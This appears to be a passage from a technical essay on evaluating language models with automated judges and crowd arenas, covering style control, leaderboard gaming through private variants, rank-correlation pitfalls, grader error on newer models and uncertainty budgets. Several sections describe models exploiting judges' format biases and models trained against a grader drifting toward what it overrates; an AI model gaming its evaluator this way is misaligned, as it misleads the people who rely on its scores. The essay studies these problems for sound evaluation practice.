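AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and its judge compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length could easily distort the result, because the same model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. The researchers fitted a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length difference to zero to estimate the win rate for answers of equal length, which narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the benchmark's Spearman rank correlation with the arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

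*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) builds Arena-Hard from 200,000 arena prompts. GPT-4 Turbo rated each prompt for qualities such as specificity and complexity, and the team kept 500 from the highest-rated topics. A judge compares each answer with GPT-4's twice, swapping the order the second time.

| Benchmark | Compared with | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
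| MT-Bench, in Zheng and colleagues | Individual votes, ties excluded | 9 | 87% agreement |
| AlpacaEval 2 with length control, in Dubois and colleagues | Arena ranking | 38 | Spearman 0.98 |
| Arena-Hard, in Li and colleagues | English arena ranking | 20 | Spearman 0.932 |
| AlpacaEval 2 with length control, in Li and colleagues | English arena ranking | 20 | Spearman 0.919 |
| MT-Bench, in Li and colleagues | English arena ranking | 20 | Spearman 0.899 |

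The often-quoted figure of 98.6% for Arena-Hard comes from a more favourable comparison, which uses only the arena's harder English prompts and adjusts for style in both the judge's verdicts and the human votes.

The models evaluated for these figures date from 2024 or earlier, and the judges were versions of GPT-4, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current judge would rank current models. Researchers still use the benchmarks, though. Anand's 2026 study of judge reliability took items from all three, and *FairJudge* (2026), a paper about a new judge, cites MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as the frameworks that established preference-based evaluation. Arena-Hard has the most lasting tie to the arena because its prompts came from there. Researchers also still use arena votes directly as a reference for judges, as Lee and colleagues did in 2026 when they tested their correction for grader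 error.

### Why an arena looks like a good reference

Dubois and colleagues call the arena a "silver standard" and acknowledge that its voters may focus on surface features. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), a study of judge panels, went further and treated arena votes as ground truth.

Crowd arenas are an appealing reference because people vote for the answer they prefer without knowing which company's model produced it. They ask whatever they like, so the voters and prompts should resemble chatbot users and their requests in general. The ratings rest on so many votes that they hardly fluctuate. By this reasoning, a benchmark that ranks models in the same order must measure the same thing, and Arena-Hard does so for about $20 per model.

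Each of these steps is partly true.

### What a vote records

Chiang and colleagues had graduate students rejudge 160 arena battles for each of two model pairs. The students checked facts with a search engine and took three to five minutes per battle. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time. They agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair and 90% on the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the lower agreement with voters to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

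Such mistakes compress the scale, as a grader's errors do. The visitors preferred GPT-4 Turbo to Llama 2 13B in 81% of battles, which corresponds to a gap of about 250 points. The two students preferred it in 87% and 89% of battles, which correspond to gaps of about 330 and 370 points. If voters' mistakes were random, this compression would not change the ranking.

But some of the mistakes are systematic. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. The arena's operators at LMSYS corrected for length and formatting in *Does style matter?* (2024), and the ranking changed. According to Arena, length had a much larger effect than headings, lists and bold text.

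This correction, called *style control*, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (\xi_A - \xi_B) + \beta x$$

Here P is the probability that model A beats model B, ξ is a model's strength, x is the difference in style between the two models' answers, and β is the effect of style on the vote. Suppose A wins 60% of its battles against B, so the left side is 0.405, and A's longer answers account for 0.25 of that. Without that effect, the left side is 0.155, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%, and A's lead falls from 70 points to 27.

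The same correction, style control, also works on automated judges. Li and colleagues told Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail, which raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5. With style control, the detailed answers scored 39.8 and the normal ones 41.7.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes how the operators extended the method to emojis and emotional tone in 2025. Arena cautions that this analysis is observational, so a positive tone might be more common in good answers rather than the reason voters prefer them. Good answers might also tend to be longer, so style control may discount some real quality along with the padding.

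Style control is also hard to reconcile with the idea that votes express what users want. If people enjoy long, cheerful answers, the uncorrected rating accurately records their preferences. The corrected rating estimates which model they would prefer if both wrote in the same style. That estimate may be more useful, but it comes from a statistical model rather than directly from votes.

### Who votes, and on what

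Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models, and the prompts reflect this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the arena, cites a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Arena-Hard contains only single-turn English prompts, so it never covered the arena's prompts in other languages.

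The site doesn't show all models equally often either. In early 2025, the most-shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, and the most-shown model from Reka, a small company, in 3.3%. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Unequal sampling gives the favoured models narrower confidence intervals and their developers more prompts to learn from, though it doesn't bias ratings by itself.

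Those prompts are valuable because many recur. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The team also trained a small model on three mixtures of data and compared it with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
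| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena objected that Arena-Hard has no human votes and "is not representative of Chatbot Arena". This is a fair objection to the untested claim that arena data would raise a model's arena rating by a similar amount, but it also weakens the case for using Arena-Hard in place of the votes. A benchmark can correlate closely with the arena across existing models and still overstate the progress of a model trained on arena data.

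### Choosing which score to publish

Developers can test unreleased models in the arena under code names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release in April 2025. The developer could then release the variant with the best score, and the other scores stayed private.

Some of the gain from this is luck, for the same reason that the winner of best-of-n sampling tends to be overrated. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice, and the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. The operators correctly pointed out that the intervals overlap, but a developer who can publish either score will publish the higher one.

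In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, the best of many variants gained 50 to 100 points. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators correctly objected that this result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, and that it mixes luck with real differences in quality. They estimate that luck alone adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes, the standard uncertainty is 6.3 points, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score too high by about 2.25 times that, or 14 points.

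Even 11 points can change a model's rank near the top of the leaderboard. In the week of 16 November 2026, IT之家 listed the tenth model at 1501 points, and 11 more would have put it fourth. Luck affects a score less as new votes arrive. If more than ten variants had been in testing, the operators said they would mark a model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 votes cast after its release.

The rest of the gain comes from picking a variant that voters actually prefer. The operators see nothing wrong with that, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, replied that they had skipped over the problem of selective publication, which encourages companies to game the ranking and hides how their other variants did.

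Both sides have a conflict of interest. Several of the audit's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena. The arena's operator sells evaluations and had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*).

Llama 4 showed how much tuning for voters can raise a model's rank. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but it wasn't the version that Meta released. The arena's operators published more than 2,000 of its battles, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model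 to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). When they added the released version, it ranked 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

### How stable the ratings are

Ratings change little from week to week. Between the second and third weeks of November 2026, the leader's rating rose from 1526 to 1527 and the runner-up's fell from 1522 to 1520, according to IT之家's weekly lists.

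Ranks are much more fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) searched 57,477 arena votes for the most influential ones. Removing two of them put a different model in first place, and removing three changed which models made the top five. The search looks for the worst case, and the two leading models were neighbouring versions of GPT-4, so losing two random votes would almost never change the leader. The paper also found arenas where intervals from the usual resampling method identified a single winner, but removing a small share of the votes produced a tie.

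Voters' standards change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs with many votes in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. But the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024.

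This is good for the arena, whose ratings depend on comparisons. It is a concern for projects whose gold labels are absolute verdicts such as "acceptable" and "not acceptable", because labels from different years may reflect different standards. Chen and colleagues estimated the drift from other models' battles and subtracted it, which reduced the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A project could make a similar correction by mixing some old outputs into each new batch for its annotators.

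A rating can also go out of date when a model leaves the arena. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had practically stopped appearing, though the operators' code listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, the team shifted the prompts from one kind of task to another and withdrew one model halfway. The final ranking differed from the one with all four models present throughout, because the withdrawn model's battles were mainly on the first kind of task.

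### A high correlation with a random top five

The last step in the argument is that a benchmark with the same ranking can replace the votes. Spearman's correlation for n models is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a benchmark covers 20 models and puts the weakest 15 in exactly the arena's order. The top five can be in any order:

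| Benchmark's order for the top five | Correlation within the top five | Correlation for all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the arena's | 1 | 1 |
| Drawn from a hat (average) | 0 | 0.985 |
| Exactly reversed | −1 | 0.970 |

A benchmark that reverses the order of the best five of 20 models but ranks the other 15 correctly still has a rank correlation of 0.97. Ranks within a group of five can't differ by much, and the 15 easy cases dominate the total. With 38 models, as in the AlpacaEval study, a benchmark could order the top ten at random, rank the rest correctly, and still average 0.98.

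The real benchmarks probably did better than that, but we can't tell from their published correlations. AlpacaEval's correlation was 0.919 instead of 0.98 in Li and colleagues' comparison, which covered only 20 leading models, although the two studies also used different versions of the arena ranking. Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in single votes, where GPT-4 agreed with people nearly 100% of the time on pairs of very unequal models and about 70% of the time on close pairs.

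Li and colleagues therefore also counted how often a benchmark and the arena both separate two models with confidence and in the same order. MT-Bench managed this for only 26.6% of pairs, despite its correlation of 0.899. Arena-Hard managed 90.9%. (The arena itself separated only 85.8% of all pairs, so these percentages probably leave out the pairs it couldn't separate.)

The arena often has no clear order among today's top models for automated benchmarks to reproduce. The models in seventh to tenth place in November 2026 were within two points of one another. A 2-point difference would be statistically significant only with about 230,000 votes for each model, by the square-root rule.

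### Tuning everything to the same votes

Agreement with the arena proves less as developers and benchmark makers rely on it more. Arena notes that developers optimise most language models with a judge or reward model that approximates human preference. Benchmark makers also prefer judges that agree with the arena. On identical Arena-Hard prompts, the correlation with the arena was 0.705 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, 0.952 with Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.965 with a combination of two judges. Choosing the judge with the highest correlation is sensible if the aim is to predict votes, but it also favours judges that share the voters' biases.

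If voters and a judge both favor bullet points, a developer can raise a model's rank in the arena and on the benchmark by training it to use more of them. The two still agree, though only the format of the model's answers has changed. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that models can exploit such format biases to climb both AlpacaEval and the arena. It also reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data were enough to create a significant bias.

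An early sign of this came in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on about 3,000 high-quality conversations. Its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its MMLU score rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. The training made the model much better at conversation, which users value, but taught it few new facts. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) later found that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

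If an arena and an automated benchmark share a bias, only evidence independent of both can reveal it. *JudgeBench* (2024) provides such evidence because its labels depend on which answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o with the Arena-Hard judge prompt scored 56.6% on it, not far above guessing. JudgeBench's pairs are deliberately hard, and the best judges of 2026 do far better on them. Still, nobody could have predicted GPT-4o's score from Arena-Hard's agreement with the arena.

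### What an arena can serve as

In a calibration chain, arena votes are gold labels from annotators who work without written criteria, usually with one vote per item and no adjudication. They are a suitable reference for what the arena's visitors prefer on the prompts they write. A company that builds a general chatbot for similar people has good reason to care about those preferences. A judge meant to predict them should be checked against recent votes on pairs of closely matched models, since almost any judge can tell a very strong model from a very weak one.

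The votes can't serve as a reference for correctness or safety. Chiang and colleagues say their study leaves out safety, and the students who checked facts disagreed with voters on roughly a quarter of battles. A project that needs a reference for correctness can still use the arena's prompts and answers and replace the votes with expert labels. At four minutes each, checking 300 battles would take one expert about 20 hours.

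## Grading models more capable than those used for calibration

Annotators, whether arena visitors or experts, can label only outputs from models that exist at the time. Benchmarks often outlast those models. HealthBench's physicians graded responses from models from 2025 or earlier, but OpenAI still uses the benchmark in late 2026. Anyone who scores a newer model with a grader calibrated on older models' outputs assumes that the grader makes the same kinds of mistakes on both.

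### The argument for reusing old error rates

Step by step, the reasoning is:

1. The project measured the grader's sensitivity and specificity on older models' outputs.
2. Apart from chance, the grader's verdict depends only on whether an output is correct.
3. The new model's outputs differ from the older ones only in how often they are correct.
4. So the grader has the same error rates on the new outputs, and the old correction gives the new model's true score.

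Lee and colleagues assume that a grader's error rates are the same on the calibration set and the benchmark, because projects normally use the same judge and prompt for both. That is a good reason to think the grader hasn't changed, but the outputs it grades have, so its error rates may differ.

The argument needs only one of its two assumptions about the outputs, so an objection has to rebut both. If verdicts depend only on correctness, other differences between models' outputs can't affect them, and if only correctness changes from one model to the next, there are no other differences.

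Imagine a new model whose wrong answers are all subtle and whose right answers all use unfamiliar methods. The grader treats each kind of answer exactly as before:

| Kind of answer | Grader accepts | Older models | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, familiar method | 95% | 80% of right answers | None |
| Right, unfamiliar method | 70% | 20% of right answers | All right answers |
| Wrong, blatant mistake | 5% | 50% of wrong answers | None |
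| Wrong, subtle mistake | 55% | 50% of wrong answers | All wrong answers |

On the older models the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, as in the earlier examples. On the new model they are 0.70 and 0.45, and J falls from 0.60 to 0.15. If the new model is right 90% of the time, the grader accepts 68.5% of its answers, and the old correction turns this into

$$\frac{0.685 - 0.30}{0.60} = 64\%$$

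An older model with a true score of 60% would get 60%, so a 30-point improvement looks like 4 points.

Subtle mistakes alone would have raised the corrected score to 94%, and unfamiliar methods alone would have lowered it to 60%. Unfamiliar methods have the larger effect because 90% of the answers are correct. As models improve, a drop in the grader's sensitivity distorts the corrected score more, and a drop in its specificity distorts it less.

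Real models are less extreme, and a better model might also explain its answers more clearly, making the correct ones easier to recognize. Determining the direction of the error therefore requires data.

### One judge on two models

Fiedler tested whether one model's error rates can be used for another. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, two small open-weight models, answered questions from MMLU-Pro. A judge read each model's reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler took the true labels from the answer key and used a random third of the questions for calibration.

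The J of 0.09 for Mistral Large's biology grading, mentioned earlier, was for Gemma's answers. On Qwen's answers, the same judge had a J of 0.38. Most of the difference was in sensitivity. The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers and 74.6% of Gemma's. Fiedler then considered a project that has labels only for Qwen, its current model, and uses Qwen's error rates to correct both scores:

| Method | Gemma | Qwen | Difference in points (95% interval) |
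|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% | +4.8 |
| Raw score | 69.9% | 82.6% | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's rates for both | 24.4% | 57.7% | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | 57.5% | 57.7% | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | 80.7% | 65.8% | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

The raw scores already ranked the models in the wrong order, and the shared correction made the error much larger. Anyone who relied on the corrected interval would confidently conclude that the better model was far worse.

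Fiedler derives how large the error should be. If model A's score gets a correction based on model B's labels, the bias is

$$\frac{\theta_A\,(q_{1,A} - q_{1,B}) - (1-\theta_A)(q_{0,A} - q_{0,B})}{J_B}$$

where θ is the true score, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. For Gemma the numerator is 0.766 × (−0.242) − 0.234 × (−0.047), or −0.174. Dividing by Qwen's J of 0.382 multiplies this by 2.6, so a mismatch of 17 points becomes an error of 46. Most of the rest of the error in Gemma's score is noise in the estimates of Qwen's error rates.

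With separate error rates, Rogan–Gladen no longer gave a confident wrong answer, but its interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the order right but overestimated the gap. The overestimate is probably sampling error, because PPI++ relies mainly on the labels when J is low.

A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also put the models in the wrong order and also accepted 74.6% of Gemma 3's correct answers, so the cause is probably something about those answers. Fiedler prompted the judges to reject inaccurate or insufficient reasoning, but the answer key counts any correct letter. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore be rejections of correct letters reached by poor reasoning.

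Fiedler recommends comparing J across models before sharing a correction between them. This check would have caught the problem in biology but not in mathematics, where the true gap was 0.3 points and Mistral Large's J values of 0.40 and 0.52 did not differ significantly. The shared correction still gave a gap of −8.9 points, with an interval of −15.6 to −3.0. In law, the raw scores were 72% and 70% when the true ones were 33% and 31%. The raw difference was almost exactly right because both scores happened to be too high by about 39 points.

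### Newer models and new subjects

Fiedler's two models are about equally capable, so the study doesn't test whether error rates change as models improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained judges to pick the correct response from a pair, using responses from models that solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems. They then tested the judges on responses from generally newer models that solved 42% to 50%. Each pair contained one right and one wrong response from the same model, so the models' success rates could not affect the result directly.

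All nine judges trained on weaker models' responses did worse on stronger models' responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. When the team trained judges on the stronger models' responses instead, eight of nine did worse on the weaker models' responses. The loss therefore seems to come from the mismatch between training and test responses, not just from stronger responses being harder to judge. It may be smaller for a prompted judge that has not been trained on a particular set of responses. New questions often reduced accuracy more than new models did. Accuracy was up to 10.2 points lower on questions that had not appeared in training, which matters for benchmarks that add harder questions as models improve.

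A correction can also become invalid when the subject matter changes. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied judges that state a probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated these probabilities in the machine-learning sense, adjusting them to match observed frequencies in one domain, such as mathematics, and then applied the same adjustment in another, such as summarization. They tested 1,176 such transfers across 13 judges and eight domains.

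In the main set of 448 transfers, a common two-parameter adjustment made the probabilities worse 34% of the time. Fitting it to 16 labels from the new domain reduced this to 12%. A one-parameter adjustment made the probabilities worse in 13% of transfers without new labels and 9% with them, so switching methods helped about as much as adding labels. The domains had only 40 items each, and the models that wrote the answers were tiny, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

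The difference in answer accuracy between two domains poorly predicted which transfers would fail. Its correlation with the change in error was 0.25 in the main set, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. A team therefore can't assume that an old correction is safe just because the new model scores close to the old one.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that unlabelled outputs alone can't establish what share of the new outputs is correct. Suppose all the new outputs look the same to the grader, and either 25% or 75% of them are correct. The unlabelled data are identical in both cases, so any method gives the same estimate, which is off by at least 25 points in one of them. Only labels on the new outputs, or an assumption about them, can rule out either case.

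### At most half the labels

If a new model needs fresh labels, a grader may still reduce the number. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on this saving. Suppose a project has gold labels for a random sample of outputs and an unlimited number of yes/no verdicts from a judge. Let b be the evaluated model's true score and A the share of its outputs on which the judge's verdict matches the gold label. If

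$$0.5 \le A \le b$$

then the squared correlation ρ² between verdicts and labels is at most 0.5. As the earlier formula for the effective number of labels implies, even unlimited verdicts can't make each label worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²), so the limit is two. No unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and labels can do better.

The condition A ≤ b means roughly that the judge is no better at judging than the model is at the task, and this limits how many labels the judge can save. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong. A judge with A = b also makes 10 mistakes. At best, it rejects all 10 wrong answers and 10 right ones, so every answer it accepts is right and half of the 20 it rejects are right. Without the judge, the variance of the labels is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. With its verdicts, the only remaining variance is among the rejected answers, which contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. A label used with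 the verdicts is therefore worth at most 0.09/0.05 = 1.8 labels used alone. If the judge's 10 mistakes are instead to accept all the wrong answers, it accepts all 100 answers and its verdicts save no labels.

A grader can become less useful as the evaluated model improves, even if the grader's accuracy stays the same. When the model is right half the time, a grader with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 makes each expert label worth up to 2.8 labels used without the grader. That figure falls to 1.3 when the model is right 95% of the time, because two thirds of the answers the grader rejects are correct.

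Using a weaker model's answers as the answer key can even reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 yes/no questions right. One evaluated model gets the same 80 right plus 5 more, and another gets the same 80 plus 15 more. Under the judge's key, the 85% model scores 95%, because it shares 15 wrong answers with the judge, and the 95% model scores 85%, because it shares only 5. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens whenever the evaluated models are right on everything the judge gets right. Real models don't fully meet that condition. When Llama 3 70B's answers served as the key for ten leading models on MMLU, the ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed.

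In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a judge's yes/no verdicts more than doubled the value of each ground-truth label only when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting the judge give probabilities helped somewhat, but the value of each label still less than doubled when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5.

Dorner and colleagues describe several ways around the limit. A judge whose error rate is a fraction ε of the evaluated model's could make each label worth up to 2/ε labels. This is realistic where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have plenty of data to train a specialized grader. Sorting outputs into groups may also help, because the judge may outperform the evaluated model on some of them.

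The grouped method of Shen and colleagues is a later attempt at this. Its largest reduction in error over the strongest competing method was equivalent to having about 1.4 times as many labels. That gain is useful, but too small to suggest that a project can do without most of its labels.

The theorem also applies to human graders. If crowd workers' majority vote is less accurate than the evaluated model, even unlimited crowd votes can at most double the value of each expert label.

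### Mistakes that capable models share

*JudgeBench* starts from the premise that more sophisticated responses require stronger judges. But a judge as capable as the model it evaluates may make the same mistakes.

To study this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended *error consistency*, a measure of how similar two models are that isn't inflated by their accuracy. Error consistency applies the chance correction of Cohen's kappa to how often two models are both right or both wrong. The extended version also uses the models' probabilities and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

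Nine judges then graded 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions without seeing the key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation reflects ability, since good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the team controlled for accuracy on the multiple-choice version of the same questions. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen 2.5 7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% against 41% for Qwen 2.5 7B.

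Multiple-choice accuracy imperfectly measures how well a model writes out an answer, so ability may still explain some of the remaining correlation. The rest most likely arises because a judge accepts a wrong answer when it would have made the same mistake.

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. If that trend has continued, a judge's specificity on old, weak models will overstate its specificity on new ones. Choosing a judge from another company only partly helps, because judges also favour similar models outside their own family. The problem is even worse for models trained against the grader, since training steers them towards whatever the grader overrates.

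### Commutability

An old calibration set may lack what laboratory medicine calls commutability, which means that a reference sample behaves like real patient samples when measured. Laboratories check their instruments with reference samples, which manufacturers often freeze-dry so that they keep for years, or spike with the substance being measured. This processing can change how an instrument reads the sample. Suppose two instruments agree on fresh blood from patients, but one reads 10% higher on the processed sample. If a technician adjusts that instrument to match the reference value, it will read too low for every patient.

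A reference sample is *commutable* if the results of two measurement procedures are related in the same way for that sample as for real samples. To test this, a laboratory runs the reference sample and a range of patient samples through both procedures and checks whether the reference sample's results fit the pattern of the patient samples' results.

In AI grading, the two procedures are the expert labels and the grader, and the new model's outputs are the patient samples. A calibration set is commutable for a new model if the grader's verdicts relate to the expert labels in the same way on the calibration set as on the new model's outputs. Fiedler's biology labels from Qwen were not commutable for Gemma, even though the questions, judge and prompt were the same.

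The test needs many labels. With sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.70 and 100 labels of each kind for each model, the difference between two J values has a standard uncertainty of about 0.08. A project would reliably notice a fall from 0.60 to 0.15 but could easily miss one from 0.60 to 0.50. A project that has collected 200 labels on the new model's outputs may as well use them to estimate the model's score, with PPI++ if they are a random sample.

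### When the answer key is wrong

Fresh labels work only if the experts providing them are more reliable than the evaluated model. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) came close to the point where this condition fails. It collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with a specialist's solution. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less.

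OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra initially appeared to have got several more problems wrong than it had. When the team went back to the specialists, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer matched the corrected solution in every case. Its final score, with web search, was 49 out of 50.

Each faulty solution in the key would have lowered Astra's score by two percentage points. If there had been four, the score would have been 90% instead of 98%, and four of the five apparent failures would have been errors in the key. In an ordinary calibration against that key, a grader that marked Astra's answers correctly would have looked lenient.

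Because only disagreements are rechecked, mistakes that a model shares with the answer key stay hidden. The risk is smaller here than with yes/no labels because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess, so two independent mistakes would almost never match. However, some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, which makes a shared mistake more plausible.

### Comparing the remedies

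*Fresh labels for each model* address the extrapolation most directly, since they don't rely on older outputs. They are also the most expensive remedy, because experts must label outputs again for every model. At 15 minutes each, 200 labels take an expert 50 hours. If the model's true score is 90%, those labels give a standard uncertainty of 2.1 percentage points, and using the best judge that the halving theorem allows would reduce it to 1.6. Experts can also mislabel a model's answers, which may be hard to judge for anyone who hasn't solved the problem.

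Experts write a *reference solution* once per question, and it can then be used to grade every later model. The judge only has to compare an answer with the reference, which is usually easier than solving the problem, so even a fairly weak judge can be accurate enough that the theorem's condition doesn't hold. Reference solutions work best when the solution ends in a definite result. A judge that compares a proof or a treatment plan with the reference step by step may reject a correct answer that uses a different method, as in the thought experiment.

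*Machine-checked answers* make a judge unnecessary. Chandra and colleagues considered using a judge to compare formulas, which can look different and still be equivalent, but decided that it would add another source of error. They instead gave the models specific values to put into the formulas and compared the resulting numbers. An unfamiliar method then doesn't affect grading, but a wrong key still causes errors. Converting problems to numerical answers can also introduce mistakes. After the final runs, the team found two problems that had left a convention unspecified, so it had to accept more than one answer. Tests can replace the key for computer code, and a proof checker can replace it for mathematics, but people still have to make sure that the tests or the formal statement capture what they meant to ask.

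The main drawback is that many tasks have no answer of this kind. Chandra and colleagues point out that a concrete calculation comes late in physics research, after someone has chosen a theory and found a good question. A benchmark restricted to checkable answers leaves out those earlier steps. It also leaves out most health advice, which can't be reduced to a number.

*Overlapping calibration* is a compromise for tasks that need a judge. When a new generation of models appears, experts label a modest sample of its outputs and some from the previous generation. If the grader's error rates look the same on both, the project pools the labels. If they differ, it drops the older ones. Singh and colleagues tried something similar when they took judges trained on older models' responses and trained them further on newer ones. The loss of accuracy on the newer responses shrank from 5.5 to 2.9 points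 for one judge, from 1.6 to 0.4 for another and from 3.2 to 0.8 for a third.

Overlapping calibration misses small changes when the samples are small. Random changes would partly cancel over the generations, but if each generation's mistakes are a little subtler than the last one's, the errors are all in the same direction. A project that pools its labels every time and misses a 2-point bias at each step could be 10 points off after five generations, even though each comparison looked fine. An occasional calibration on new labels alone would reveal the accumulated error.

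## An uncertainty budget for a benchmark scored by a judge

An *uncertainty budget* is a table that lists every source of uncertainty in a result, the size of each, and its effect on the total uncertainty. Calibration laboratories make these tables for the results they certify. A benchmark team can do the same for a judge's score, so that one interval reflects errors from every link of the calibration chain.

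### The procedure

The standard procedure comes from JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which metrologists call the GUM, after its subtitle *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement*. It goes back to a 1977 request from the world's highest authority in metrology, which was concerned that laboratories had no common way to state uncertainty. JCGM (2023) lists it as one part of a larger set of guides. The steps are:

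1. Say what is being measured.
2. Write the formula that turns the inputs into the result. It should contain every input that could add noticeable uncertainty, including corrections.
3. Estimate each input and give it a standard uncertainty, u.
4. Multiply each u by a coefficient c, the change in the result per unit change in that input. (The GUM calls c a sensitivity coefficient, which has nothing to do with a grader's sensitivity.)
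5. Combine the products. If the inputs' errors are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is

$$u_c = \sqrt{(c_1u_1)^2 + (c_2u_2)^2 + \dots}$$

6. Multiply $u_c$ by a *coverage factor* k to get an interval. With k = 2, the interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

The first step needs more detail when the result has to be more accurate. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about one metre long. Stating its length to the nearest micrometre requires specifying the temperature and pressure, but neither matters to the nearest millimetre. Similarly, a benchmark needs every criterion worded precisely if it ranks models a point apart, but it can leave some loosely worded if it only has to separate good models from bad ones.

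Benchmark teams often don't specify which questions a score is meant to cover. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all questions of that kind. Random variation in which questions were included adds uncertainty only to generalized accuracy. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy.

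### Type A and Type B

The GUM sorts uncertainties by how people evaluate them. A *Type A* evaluation uses statistics on repeated observations, such as the spread of 2,000 verdicts. A *Type B* evaluation uses other information, such as earlier data, a calibration certificate or experience with similar instruments.

A Type B evaluation must still produce a standard deviation, and the GUM gives simple rules for this. If a certificate gives the uncertainty of a one-kilogram weight as 240 micrograms "at the three standard deviation level", the standard uncertainty is 80 micrograms. If someone knows only that an error lies within ±a and considers every value equally likely, the standard uncertainty is a/√3. If they would give two-to-one odds that the error lies within ±a, the standard uncertainty is a.

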